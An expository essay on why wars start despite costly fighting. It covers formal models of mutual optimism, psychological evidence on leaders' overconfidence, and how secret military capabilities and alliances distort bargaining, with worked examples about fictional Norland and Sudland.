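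Two general results follow for crises in which either side can start a war and neither chooses its action at random. If one government might receive information that would make it optimistic, there is always some risk of war. And if war ever happens between two optimistic governments, it must also happen in some situation where at least one side is not optimistic. In their 2011 paper, Fey and Ramsay compare the second result to offices that students share in pairs. Either student can switch on the light, and a light is sometimes on when only one of them is there, so Fey and Ramsay conclude that having both students there is not what causes the light to be on.

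The analogy supports less than they claim, because a second student may still make it more likely that the light is on. Similarly, a second optimistic government may make war more likely even though one would have been enough.

### Which kind of mutual optimism

The claim that mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war also depends on what "mutual optimism" means. In the example where B is either weak or strong, war followed even though the two estimates added up to only 1.15, which left room for a deal.

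If mutual optimism means that the estimates add up to more than 1, it was necessary for war in that example, because only a strong B fought and an uncertain A always underestimates a strong B. It was not sufficient, because if A had put the probability of a strong B at 0.7, A would have made the safe offer and kept the peace even though the estimates would have totalled 1.09. This kind of optimism is not necessary for war in every crisis, since a government may also gamble on a rival's unknown costs of fighting.

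For bargaining, Fey and Ramsay (2011) use the stricter definition of mutual optimism, under which the estimates must leave no bargaining range. A and B were not mutually optimistic by that definition, so their war shows that mutual optimism is not necessary for war. It would be sufficient in this example. If fighting cost each side only 0.05, the excess of 0.15 would be larger than the total cost of 0.10, and A and a strong B would certainly fight. Fey and Ramsay find that when both sides have private information and can be of many different strengths, mutual optimism in this strict sense is either not necessary or not sufficient, and may be neither.

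Slantchev and Tarar define optimism in a third way. A is optimistic if it thinks the chance that B is weak is high enough to justify the low offer, and B is optimistic if it is strong. Under these definitions, war occurs exactly when both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay object that this is circular, because A's optimism is defined as the condition under which A risks war. They also question how B can be optimistic when it knows the true odds. Both points seem right. They add that the exact match disappears if B is even slightly unsure of A's strength, since a weak B will then sometimes fight. This objection matters less, because the chance that a weak B fights shrinks to zero as B's uncertainty does.

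### Different priors

Without a common prior, a government may learn nothing from a rival's willingness to fight. In the earlier example, A's generals trust an untried weapon far more than B's do. If both sides have seen the same trials and neither has any secrets, then when B prepares to fight, A assumes that B has misjudged the weapon, and B explains A's confidence in the same way.

In that example, A expects war to be worth 0.76 after costs, and B expects it to be worth 0.28. If the proposed settlement gave A 0.74 and B 0.26, both would choose to fight even though either could stop the war. *Mutual Optimism and War* cites a 2004 model by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam in which governments with different prior beliefs can go to war.

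Two governments that both expect to win because they started with different priors are rational if rationality requires only that each hold consistent beliefs and revise them correctly when new evidence arrives. A common prior is a further assumption, which consistency does not require.

Fey and Ramsay prove that the two ways of relaxing their model are formally equivalent. Any model in which flawless learners start from different priors can be rewritten as one in which flawed learners share a prior, without changing the governments' reasons to act. They call the choice largely a matter of taste, but they prefer flawed learning because a difference in priors leaves the source of the disagreement unexplained. A historian who knew only what two governments did therefore could not tell whether they had reasoned badly or started from different assumptions.

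Different priors are easiest to defend when the two governments have little shared experience, as with an untested weapon. If they still disagreed about how well the weapon worked after seeing it used in several battles, it would be harder to call both of them rational.

### Poor learning

In Fey and Ramsay's original model, leaders still settle rather than fight even if they make certain errors of reasoning, such as ignoring bad news or failing to notice what the absence of a warning implies. This result requires that leaders never rule out the true situation. It also requires that if the sets of possibilities they would consider in two different situations overlap, one set contains the other.

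An example based on one in their appendix shows how war can occur when the second condition fails. There are three possible situations, with probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, and A would win only in the second. In that situation, A knows it would win. In the first, A rules out only the third, and in the third it rules out only the first, so it puts its chances at 3/5 in both of the situations in which it would lose. A better reasoner would also rule out the second situation, because it would know if that situation held. B cannot tell the three situations apart and correctly puts its own chances at 4/7. If war costs each side 0.05 and the alternative is an even split, both choose to fight.

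Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, describes a more ordinary mistake, in which governments correctly predict how often their rivals will fight but do not connect a rival's decision to fight with its strength. This raises their expected gain from war. Serena calls the account "game-free" because its main result does not depend on the rules of any particular crisis.

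In the random-strength example, such governments would stop at the first step, and all those with a strength above 60 would remain willing to fight. When two of them met, they would put their chances of winning at 0.8 on average, but the true average would be 0.5. Serena compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where a bidder overpays because he does not consider that he would win only if others thought the object was worth less. These governments know their own strength exactly, so they can make this mistake without the psychological bias of overrating their own armies.

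### What remains of the explanation

In their 2007 paper, Fey and Ramsay argue that when the evidence supports several explanations of a war, historians should favour those consistent with rational behaviour. They suggest that Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 may reflect fear of Russia's growing strength rather than confidence in victory.

That may be true of Germany, but the theorem is not evidence for it. The theorem does not show that German leaders shared a prior with their enemies or drew the right conclusions from their enemies' behaviour. Also, not every government involved could have stopped the war on its own, since Serbia could not have prevented an Austrian attack by declining to fight.

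The theorem rules out a simple version of Blainey's account, in which two fully rational governments with a common prior both choose a war that either could have avoided on the same terms. But private information could still lead a government to demand too much, or to attack a rival it would have left alone had it known more. In such cases, it would be enough for a historian to show that one government misjudged the other and, with a better estimate, would have made or accepted an offer that kept the peace. The historian would not need to show that both sides expected to win.

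## Why leaders overrate their chances

Norland's ministers put their chances of winning at 75 per cent when their own evidence supported only 60. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argued that leaders make such mistakes because they share biases that psychologists find in most people, and that states are no more rational than the people who run them.

### Positive illusions

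Positive illusions take three forms. People overrate their own abilities and character, exaggerate their control over events, and expect a better future for themselves than for others. *Hawkish Biases* (2009), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, gives examples of all three. In one survey, 94 per cent of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. People bet more readily on the roll of a die when they roll it themselves. Founders of small businesses typically put their chances of success at 80 per cent or more, although only about a third of such businesses succeed.

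An illusion of control is especially misleading in a contest, because each side focuses on its own actions and neglects what its rival will do. Stress, which leaders feel in most crises, makes people prefer strategies that give them a sense of control, even when those strategies work less well. Expertise doesn't seem to help much. In one experiment, professional financial analysts were as overconfident about questions in their own field as students were.

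Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that the bias may vary between cultures. One study found much less unrealistic optimism among Japanese people than among Canadians. But Japan's leaders misjudged American resolve badly enough to attack the United States in 1941, so a national average is a poor guide to what a particular cabinet will believe.

The history of wars cannot by itself prove that leaders have such a bias, because governments that rate their chances low rarely start wars, just as people who expect to fail rarely start businesses. Even if governments' errors were evenly balanced between optimism and pessimism, the governments that chose to attack would still be too optimistic on average. To show that leaders lean towards optimism in general, a researcher has to look at crises that ended peacefully, or measure people's confidence before they decide.

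### Two wars and two peaceful crises

Johnson compared two crises that led to war (1914 and Vietnam) with two that did not (Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962). He concluded that positive illusions strongly influenced policy in the two wars, where leaders overestimated themselves, underestimated their adversaries and resorted to force against unreasonable odds. His doctoral thesis, *Who dares wins* (2004), covers the same four cases and argues that leaders avoided war over Czechoslovakia and Cuba because something restrained their illusions.

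This comparison is fairer than a study of wars alone, but the four crises differed in many ways besides the leaders' confidence. In the Cuban missile crisis, both sides had nuclear weapons. When the damage from a war would far outweigh anything either side could gain, there is a settlement that both governments would prefer to war, even if both are very optimistic about winning. The peaceful outcome in 1962 therefore doesn't show that Kennedy and Khrushchev judged their chances accurately.

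Even if Johnson is right that Britain's leaders did not overrate themselves at Munich in 1938, it doesn't follow that they saw the military balance clearly. British ministers expected German bombers to do far more damage to London than Germany could then have managed. Their caution therefore came partly from overrating Germany, and the settlement they accepted delayed war by less than a year.

Hindsight can also mislead historians. Leaders express both hope and fear in most crises, and a historian who knows that a war followed will find the hopeful remarks more telling. An experiment can avoid this by recording people's expectations before anyone knows what they will do.

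### A war game over diamonds

Johnson, the political scientist Rose McDermott and five colleagues published such an experiment in 2006 as *Overconfidence in wargames*. About 200 volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, played a game over a computer network. Each led an imaginary country in a dispute with another over diamonds. Before the game, each volunteer predicted their rank among all the players. The experimenters took saliva samples to measure testosterone.

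In the game Kahneman and Renshon describe, a player could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing in each of six rounds. Players also divided their country's wealth between military forces, infrastructure and cash. The experimenters paid them for taking part and told them to expect a bonus if they won. Several strategies could win, so attacking was not the only good way to play.

Most players thought they would do better than average, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were the most confident. According to Innovation Principles (2006), a blog that reposted New Scientist's report, the attackers had ranked themselves about 60th out of 200 on average, and the players who avoided war about 75th. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th, so the peaceful players also overrated themselves, though by less.

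The researchers found that "those who expected to do best tended to do worst," so the confident players did not know something that the others had missed. Their poorer results may have come partly from fighting, if it used up wealth that more cautious players kept.

*Dead Certain*, a later paper by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), notes that the men in the war game were overconfident and the women were not. The link between confidence and unprovoked attack was also statistically significant only among men. Within each sex, a player's testosterone level did not correlate with how well the player expected to do, which counts against testosterone as the explanation. The comparison has to be within each sex because men have much more testosterone than women, so in a mixed group anything men do more often will correlate with testosterone, whatever its cause.

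Personality may matter more. *Finger length ratio (2D : 4D) and sex differences in aggression* (2007), a related study of a simulated war game, found that highly narcissistic men had more than ten times the odds of attacking. But the personality traits it measured did not explain why men and women behaved differently.

In the 2006 experiment, players who attacked tended to have been more confident beforehand. This doesn't show that confidence caused the attacks, because the experimenters measured confidence but didn't control it. Competitive people might both expect to do well and enjoy attacking. A firmer test would be to raise the confidence of randomly chosen players, perhaps by giving them false scores in a practice round, and see whether they attacked more often. The players also predicted their final place among 200 people rather than their chance of defeating their opponent, which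 is what matters in Blainey's theory.

### Confidence in imagined crises

*Dead Certain* examined the question in a more realistic political setting. In May 2007, Johnson and colleagues asked 130 men at the University of California at Santa Barbara to imagine that they were president of the United States. The men read about three crises: hijackers holding an airliner in Saudi Arabia, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a newly elected socialist in Latin America who had nationalised American companies. For each crisis, they chose whether to make concessions, negotiate or use force, and were told that there was no right answer. They then rated their chosen policy's likelihood of success from 0 to 10.

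Overall, the men chose negotiation 56 per cent of the time, force 34 per cent and concessions 10 per cent. Men who chose more aggressive policies tended to be more confident that those policies would work. The rank correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. When two men differed in both confidence and aggression, the more confident one chose the more aggressive policy about six times in ten. The link was similar in the Afghan and Latin American crises, but too weak to be statistically significant in the hijacking.

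General optimism about life did not predict aggression. Conservative political views predicted it better than confidence did, with a correlation of 0.31. Confidence still helped to predict aggression after the researchers controlled for ideology, but the correlation between the two almost vanished among Republicans and among Democrats, and remained strong only among independents.

Unlike the war game, this study could not measure overconfidence. An imaginary raid has no outcome, so there is no way to tell whether a man who gave it eight out of ten was too hopeful.

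The correlation may also reflect caution about using force rather than overconfidence. A failed rescue can kill the hostages, while failed talks may leave time to try something else, so a sensible person would want to be surer of success before choosing force. Even perfectly calibrated people would then show the same pattern. The researchers rejected this explanation, arguing that concessions can do just as much harm indirectly and noting that Republicans tended to be more confident than Democrats even when both had chosen the same policy. But none of those party differences was statistically significant, and they don't explain why people who chose force were surer than people who chose talks.

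Another problem is that the men rated their confidence after choosing, so they may have been talking themselves into a decision they had already made. The researchers replied that this would raise confidence in every choice, not just aggressive ones. That is true only if every choice needs the same amount of justification, and someone who has just decided to bomb a mountain pass may need more reassurance than someone who has decided to hold talks.

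### Whether biases favour hawks

Kahneman and Renshon make a broader claim, which does not depend on these two experiments. Imagine a leader with two advisers, a hawk who is suspicious of the rival and favours force, and a dove who favours compromise. Kahneman and Renshon argue that psychological biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. Their original 2007 article, which Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) quotes, held that every bias on their list favoured hawks. The 2009 chapter says "almost without exception", and discusses seven:

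- **Positive illusions** make leaders overrate their chances in war and their strength in negotiations.
- **The fundamental attribution error** leads people to explain a rival's behaviour by its character and to neglect the pressures on it.
- **The illusion of transparency** makes leaders think that others can see their intentions, so a peaceful government does too little to reassure its rival.
- **Loss aversion** makes a concession feel larger than an equal gain.
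- **Risk seeking in losses** leads the losing side to gamble on more fighting instead of accepting a certain defeat.
- **Pseudo-certainty** leads a government to assume the worst about a rival and refuse concessions that might help that rival in a later war.
- **Reactive devaluation** makes people think less of a proposal because the rival made it.

The evidence comes mostly from experiments that had nothing to do with war. In a famous one on the attribution error, people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro assumed that the writers believed what they had written, even when told that someone else had assigned the position. Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes an example of reactive devaluation from the chapter, in which Israeli Jews thought less of an actual Israeli peace plan when told that Palestinians had written it.

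Of the seven biases, only positive illusions directly affect a leader's estimate of who would win. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is bent on conquest may go to war with an accurate view of the odds, and so may a leader who gambles to avoid a loss. If all seven biases cause wars, then many wars that begin in error do not begin with false optimism about strength.

The journalist Matthew Continetti objected that doves show the same biases. A dove may read too much into a rival's friendly behaviour, just as a hawk may read too much into its hostile behaviour. Kahneman and Renshon accept that this can happen, and say that more politicians in the 1930s should have attributed Hitler's behaviour to his character instead of to the Treaty of Versailles. They also note that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations.

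Another journalist, Matthew Yglesias, defended Kahneman and Renshon on the ground that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side. But this counts only mistaken decisions to fight. Mistaken decisions to stay at peace are harder to see than disastrous wars, because a government may never find out that it made one. As Caplan pointed out, Kahneman and Renshon admit that hindsight might mislead them but do not check whether each bias on their list could also favour doves. Loss aversion could, because although it makes a leader reluctant to give up territory, it should also make him reluctant to risk his army and his cities.

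Caplan thought they had left out an important bias, the wish to say what sounds good. "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better in a cabinet meeting than "Maybe we'll lose." He offered this as a criticism, but it strengthens their case, because this bias gives advisers a reason to sound more hopeful than they are.

### How sure officials are

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. These respondents were much closer than students or volunteers to the people who decide whether to go to war. They were taking advanced courses at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. In most classes, more than 90 per cent took part.

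Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This produced 63,130 judgements. Only about 57 per cent of the statements that officials rated 90 per cent likely were true, as were about 32 per cent of those they rated 10 per cent likely. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

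Friedman scored the officials' accuracy by squaring the gap between each estimate and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 57 per cent of the statements given that estimate are true, the average score is about 0.35. Answering "50 per cent" to everything would score 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought likelier were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

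The pattern appeared in all nineteen groups, among men and women, and among officers and civilians. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys, and more overconfident than the volunteers in a large forecasting project.

Overconfidence in Friedman's sense means being too sure of a judgement, whether that judgement is optimistic or pessimistic. An official who gives his country a 10 per cent chance of winning when the true figure is 32 per cent is overconfident, even though he is too pessimistic about the war. The survey therefore supports the general claim that officials trust their own judgement too much, but it is not direct evidence that they overrate their own armies.

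Friedman found that the officials were more often wrong when they thought a statement likely than when they thought it unlikely, which suggests that they could more easily imagine how a statement might be true than false. To check that the wording had not caused this, he asked some officials for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions asked in two versions like this, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and to more than 100 per cent on 244 of the questions.

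Friedman suggests that this bias towards false positives may help to explain mutual optimism. If Norland's staff ask whether Norland would win and Sudland's staff ask whether Sudland would win, their estimates could add up to 110 per cent even without national pride on either side. But a 10-point excess rules out a settlement only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be worth less than a tenth of the prize, so this bias alone would be dangerous mainly when both sides expected light losses.

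Friedman also tried to reduce this overconfidence. Some officials began the survey by spending about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better by being less certain. These officials had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and almost all the improvement came from greater caution. This is a large effect for such a short exercise, though the trained officials still did worse than someone who answered "50 per cent" every time. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

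A more basic limit of surveys is that officials put less effort into them than into real decisions. Friedman says his results measure intuition, which he thinks matters because first impressions influence later judgements and leaders often have little time. Most of the questions were about present facts, but overconfidence was at least as strong in the forecasts he collected. Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time.

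An earlier study of real intelligence work reached the opposite result. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who covered the Middle East, and found them systematically underconfident, meaning that the forecasts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Friedman points out that this sample came from one office in one country, and that studies of American intelligence judgements have had mixed results. One of these found that American estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

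The Canadian result is compatible with Friedman's because the two studies measured different things. The officials in Friedman's study answered quickly and alone, while the Canadian analysts made their forecasts as part of their job. Some scholars think that intelligence agencies discourage analysts from taking risks, which would push their estimates towards the middle. If so, officials with overconfident instincts can work for an organisation that produces overly cautious forecasts.

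### Advisers, armies and national myths

Advisers can correct a leader's optimism or add to it, even if they are unbiased as a group. Suppose Norland has five equally able generals, who honestly put its chances of winning at 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75 per cent. Their average is 60, which is correct. If its leader listens to the most confident general, he will hear 75. According to the 2007 article that Opinio Juris quotes, leaders make this kind of choice because optimism makes them receptive to advisers with very favourable estimates.

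Advisers who doubt their side would win may also keep quiet or tone down their warnings. If a colonel, a general and a minister each raise an estimate by five percentage points before passing it on, a 60 per cent chance of victory becomes 75 per cent by the time it reaches the prime minister, even though each of them exaggerated only slightly.

Armies have reasons both to understate and to overstate their chances in a war. A general asking for money will stress the enemy's strength, but he may also not want to admit that his troops can't carry out a mission. A leader could look for these biases by comparing what the army says during budget talks with what it says in a crisis. Exercises also help if the officers playing the enemy are free to win.

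Discussion does not reliably correct leaders' overconfidence. Friedman reviews research in which people with varied views corrected one another's errors, and other research in which like-minded groups became more extreme than their members had been. Dissent does not always change a leader's decision either. In 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Lyndon Johnson that no one could assure him of victory in Vietnam, however many troops he sent. Johnson listened to Ball's argument but still sent more troops.

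National myths influence what leaders believe before they receive any advice. A country that celebrates its victories and forgets its defeats will have ministers who expect to win and a public that resents being told otherwise. A myth can also keep a country from learning from a defeat. After 1918, German nationalists claimed that civilians at home had betrayed an undefeated army, which implied that the army could win next time. Individuals likewise protect their confidence. Friedman cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock showing that experts take full credit when they are right and explain away their mistakes. National memory can also make leaders more cautious if people remember the harm done by past wars.

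Warning people about a bias sometimes reduces it. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* reports a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which people who had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better. But when researchers made people more aware of the attribution error, the error got worse. Friedman recommends regularly scoring officials' judgements and asking them to weigh several possibilities instead of one. For a government considering war, that would mean estimating the chances of defeat and stalemate as well as victory, and checking that the three add up to 100 per cent.

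### When overconfidence pays

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) uses a computer simulation to explore why overconfidence might persist even if it leads to lost wars. The simulation divides a grid of 900 provinces among 50 states. Each state multiplies its own strength by a fixed confidence factor when it decides whether to attack. A factor of 1 is accurate, and anything higher is overconfident. At the start, the typical state is accurate. Every state sees its neighbours' true strength, so it can be wrong only about its own strength.

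In each round, states collect resources from their provinces and look for the neighbour they are most likely to beat. They attack if they think their chance of winning is better than even. A state with a strength of 100 and a confidence factor of 1.5 believes its strength is 150, so it will attack a neighbour with a strength of 130, even though that neighbour is stronger. Actual strength determines who is more likely to win, and the winner takes a province. A state that fights on several fronts has to divide its resources. A province that breaks away to form a new state inherits the old state's confidence factor.

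Overconfident states came to dominate the grid, although the researchers had reason to expect them to die out because their extra wars were against stronger opponents. In every setting the researchers tried without additional war costs, the typical confidence factor at the end was above 1, and it averaged about 1.6 across these settings. Moderately overconfident states did best, while those that wildly overrated themselves did poorly.

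Johnson and colleagues give three reasons why overconfidence can help states win. First, overconfident states fight more often, and although many are destroyed, a few win several wars in a row and become large enough to keep winning. Second, they are more likely to attack a weak state at the same time as another neighbour does, which forces the victim to split its defences. Third, overconfidence makes up for excessive caution when states will attack only with a large advantage. For example, if states attack only when they think they are twice as strong as their target, a state that correctly judges its strength to be 100 will leave a neighbour of 70 alone, although it would probably win. If the same state thinks its strength is 150, it will attack.

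These results depend on the model's rules. If states are willing to attack when the odds are against them, underconfident states do better, because underestimating their own strength keeps them out of bad wars. When the researchers made fighting destroy resources on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the damage increased. The model leaves out defensive alliances, which the researchers say could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfident ones.

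The model also leaves out bargaining. States in the simulation can attack or wait, but they can't negotiate a settlement, such as by offering a neighbour half a province. The model therefore can't measure the harm that overconfidence does by preventing settlements, or the better terms that a slightly overconfident government may win.

The model offers a possible but indirect explanation of the bias. It shows that an attitude can spread among states even if it destroys many of the states that hold it, but not how overconfidence arose in human minds. *The evolution of overconfidence*, by Johnson and Fowler, takes up that question. Some writers had suggested that overrating oneself can increase ambition and persistence or make a bluff more convincing, and the paper's model showed that overconfidence could evolve under a wide range of conditions. An evolved bias could outlast its usefulness.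 A man who overrated himself in a fight could see his opponent and back off, but a modern leader may be far from the battlefield and learn of his mistake only after his army is committed.

The model is much weaker as an excuse for overconfident leaders. Most simulations ended with one state conquering the whole grid. Overconfidence improved a state's odds of being that survivor, but nearly all states, bold or cautious, disappeared. A government that wants its country to survive rather than rule the world has little reason to copy the winner. In the 2006 war game, where players could negotiate and build up their wealth, the most confident players tended to finish worst.

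The economist Robin Hanson asked in Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* whether overconfidence brings larger or smaller advantages in foreign policy than it brought our ancestors. He accepted that war is bad for the world, but thought that people who are unwilling to sacrifice themselves for the world should also ask whether war is good for them. Johnson and colleagues doubt that it is today, because they think modern wars have become too destructive, and they do not claim that overconfidence still brings an advantage. The leaders who choose war often do not suffer its harm themselves, they add, so that harm may do little to remove the bias from the people whose judgement matters most.

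## What secret military advantages do to the risk of war

Even unbiased leaders can misjudge a rival that hides part of its strength. The rival might get better terms from them by revealing that strength, but it may keep the secret even when the result is a war that neither government wanted.

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) describe clandestine capabilities, which work only, or work best, while the rival does not know of them. A new tank or missile, by contrast, still works after the enemy has heard of it. Most clandestine capabilities exploit a flaw that the rival could repair. For example, the United States allegedly used cyber and electronic attacks to make North Korean missiles fail. North Korea's engineers could remove the weaknesses if they knew which ones the attacks exploited.

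If a state keeps a military capability secret, its rival bargains as though it did not exist, so the capability deters nobody and wins no concessions. If the state merely claims to have it, the rival will probably suspect a bluff. If the state demonstrates it convincingly, the rival may learn how to defend against it, which would make it useless in both war and bargaining. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that his department would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage", but he did not say how to choose when one capability could serve both purposes.

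### One secret and two

Suppose that, on the public evidence, Norland and Sudland each have an even chance of winning a war over the coast, and that each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the coast's value by fighting. Without secrets, both would rather accept any division that gives Norland between 0.40 and 0.60 of the coast than fight. The table shows what happens when one or both hide an advantage that the other does not suspect. The last row assumes that equal advantages cancel out.

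| Who hides what | Norland's estimate of its chances | Sudland's estimate of its chances | Norland's true chances | Least Norland accepts | Most Sudland leaves to Norland | Possible shares for Norland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland, 15 points | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Norland, 25 points | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | none |
| Both, 15 points each | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

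If only one side has a hidden advantage, a settlement is possible when the advantage is 15 points but not when it is 25, because the total cost of fighting is 20 points. If each side has a hidden advantage of 15 points, a settlement is also impossible, because their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130 per cent, and the 30-point excess is larger than the cost of fighting.

When only Norland has a secret, Norland's estimate is right and Sudland is falsely optimistic by 15 or 25 points. When both have secrets, each is falsely optimistic by 15 points.

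Norland cannot get a better settlement by keeping its advantage secret, because Sudland will leave it at most 0.60 of the coast whether Norland has hidden 15 points, 25 points or nothing. If Sudland knew about the 25-point weapon and could not counter it, Norland could get between 0.65 and 0.85. But if Sudland could neutralise the weapon completely, disclosure would return Norland to a share of 0.40 to 0.60. Norland expects 0.65 from war, so it would then do better to fight than to reveal the weapon.

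Between these extremes, Norland's choice depends on how much of its advantage would survive disclosure. If Norland expected to settle at the middle of the new range, it would disclose the weapon only if at least 15 of the 25 points would remain after Sudland had done its best to counter the weapon.

The table also assumes that the holder knows what its secret is worth, but often it may not. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that forces which never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly, and that the weapon may not work at all. Secrecy also keeps information from a government's own officials. According to Green and Long, many participants in classified American war games have no access to the most secret programmes and have to trust that the weapons exist and will work. One wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". If Norland's weapon is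 really worth only 5 points, Norland is falsely optimistic by 20 points and Sudland by 5, and they still cannot settle.

### When a government can afford to reveal

Scholars had mostly assumed that governments would not reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that disclosure can benefit a government during a long peacetime rivalry. They say it is more likely when the government has other ways to do the same job, and when the adversary would respond slowly or badly.

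Their earlier article gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The Americans kept it secret because it could have been very valuable in a war and the Soviets could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Americans revealed that they had been listening to Soviet air defence radio. The intercepts were only one of many sources of intelligence, and the slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy would have found it hard to change its procedures. Revealing them also let the Reagan administration show that Moscow had lied about the airliner.

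The main case in the 2020 article is American anti-submarine warfare. In the 1960s the United States could find and track Soviet ballistic missile submarines. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), International Security's podcast about the article, Long says the Americans expected this tracking to warn them if the Soviets were preparing for a major war, and they had few other sources of warning. They also thought the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily, so they guarded the secret closely.

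John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed to the Soviets that the US could track their missile submarines. The Soviets then built missiles with a much longer range and began keeping the submarines near their own coast, where they could protect them. The leak may not have been their only reason, since Holmes notes that they had long preferred to operate defensively and that better missiles allowed them to do so.

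By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of their ability to find Soviet submarines. They had become confident that the Soviets' shipyards would struggle to build quieter ones, whatever the Soviets learned. Admirals spoke much more openly about this ability, including in testimony to Congress. A former policy maker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb.

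The change between the two periods fits the theory about when governments reveal secret capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about how secrecy affects the risk of war, because the superpowers stayed at peace both while the capability was secret and after the Americans began to advertise it.

In *Correspondence* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, Allison and Herzog warned that disclosure can also spread the technology. A rival that learns that something can be done may build its own version, and so may countries outside the original rivalry. If Sudland copies Norland's weapon, the odds return to even, just as they would if Sudland had blocked it, and Norland now has to defend itself against the same weapon. An advantage that is hard to counter may still be easy to copy, so a government could meet both of Green and Long's conditions and regret the disclosure.

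Sometimes a government can show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It apparently let the Soviets learn that the aircraft were a real threat while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. That does not prove the deception worked, since the Soviets might have failed to develop one anyway. The method may also be hard to repeat, because rivals will be less likely to believe a government known to plant false information, even when it tells the truth.

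A state may even reveal a secret capability in order to prompt countermeasures. In a report on selective disclosure for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, Thomas Mahnken considers revealing secret capabilities to get an adversary to spend money on defences.

### Japan's reasons for confidence in 1904

The Russo-Japanese War illustrates the dilemma. According to Fearon, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had only an even chance of winning when an imperial council chose war on 4 February 1904.

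Few Japanese above the junior ranks seem to have been highly confident, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its odds. Russia's optimism accounted for nearly all of the conflict between the two countries' estimates. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would have diverted resources from Europe, but they did not think Japan would dare to attack.

Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to, so Japan had a motive to correct Russia's estimate of Japanese strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its reformed army, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, they could have prepared for it.

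Fearon offered this explanation tentatively, because nobody had yet worked out the theory behind it. The explanation also leaves some of the Russian error unaccounted for. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of Japan's strength, so the quality of its army was not completely secret. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, writes that many Russians took a "derisory" view of the Japanese forces, and suggests that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged it. Contempt may also have contributed to the error, since leaders who despise an opponent are unlikely to look hard for evidence of its strength.

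### Secret alliances

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to test whether secrets make conflict more likely in general, which one war cannot show. Secret alliances are useful to researchers because later records show what a government was hiding at the time.

Bas and Schub calculated what chance of victory each government should have expected. According to the Chicago Policy Review, they took each state's score on an index of national capabilities and added the scores of its public and secret allies. They compared this total with the scores of the opponent and its public allies, plus an allowance for allies the opponent might be hiding. They then added the two sides' estimated chances of victory to measure mutual optimism.

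Secret advantages can push the sum of the two sides' estimated chances of winning above 100 per cent, and suspicion of such advantages can push it below. Suppose, as a simplification, that Norland and Sudland have 10 units of strength each, that Norland has a secret ally with 5, and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. Norland puts its chances at 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Sudland, unaware of the ally, puts its own at 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. The estimates add up to 110 per cent. Now suppose that neither has a secret ally but each allows for a hidden 5 units on the other side. Each puts its chances at 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent, and the sum falls to 80 per cent.

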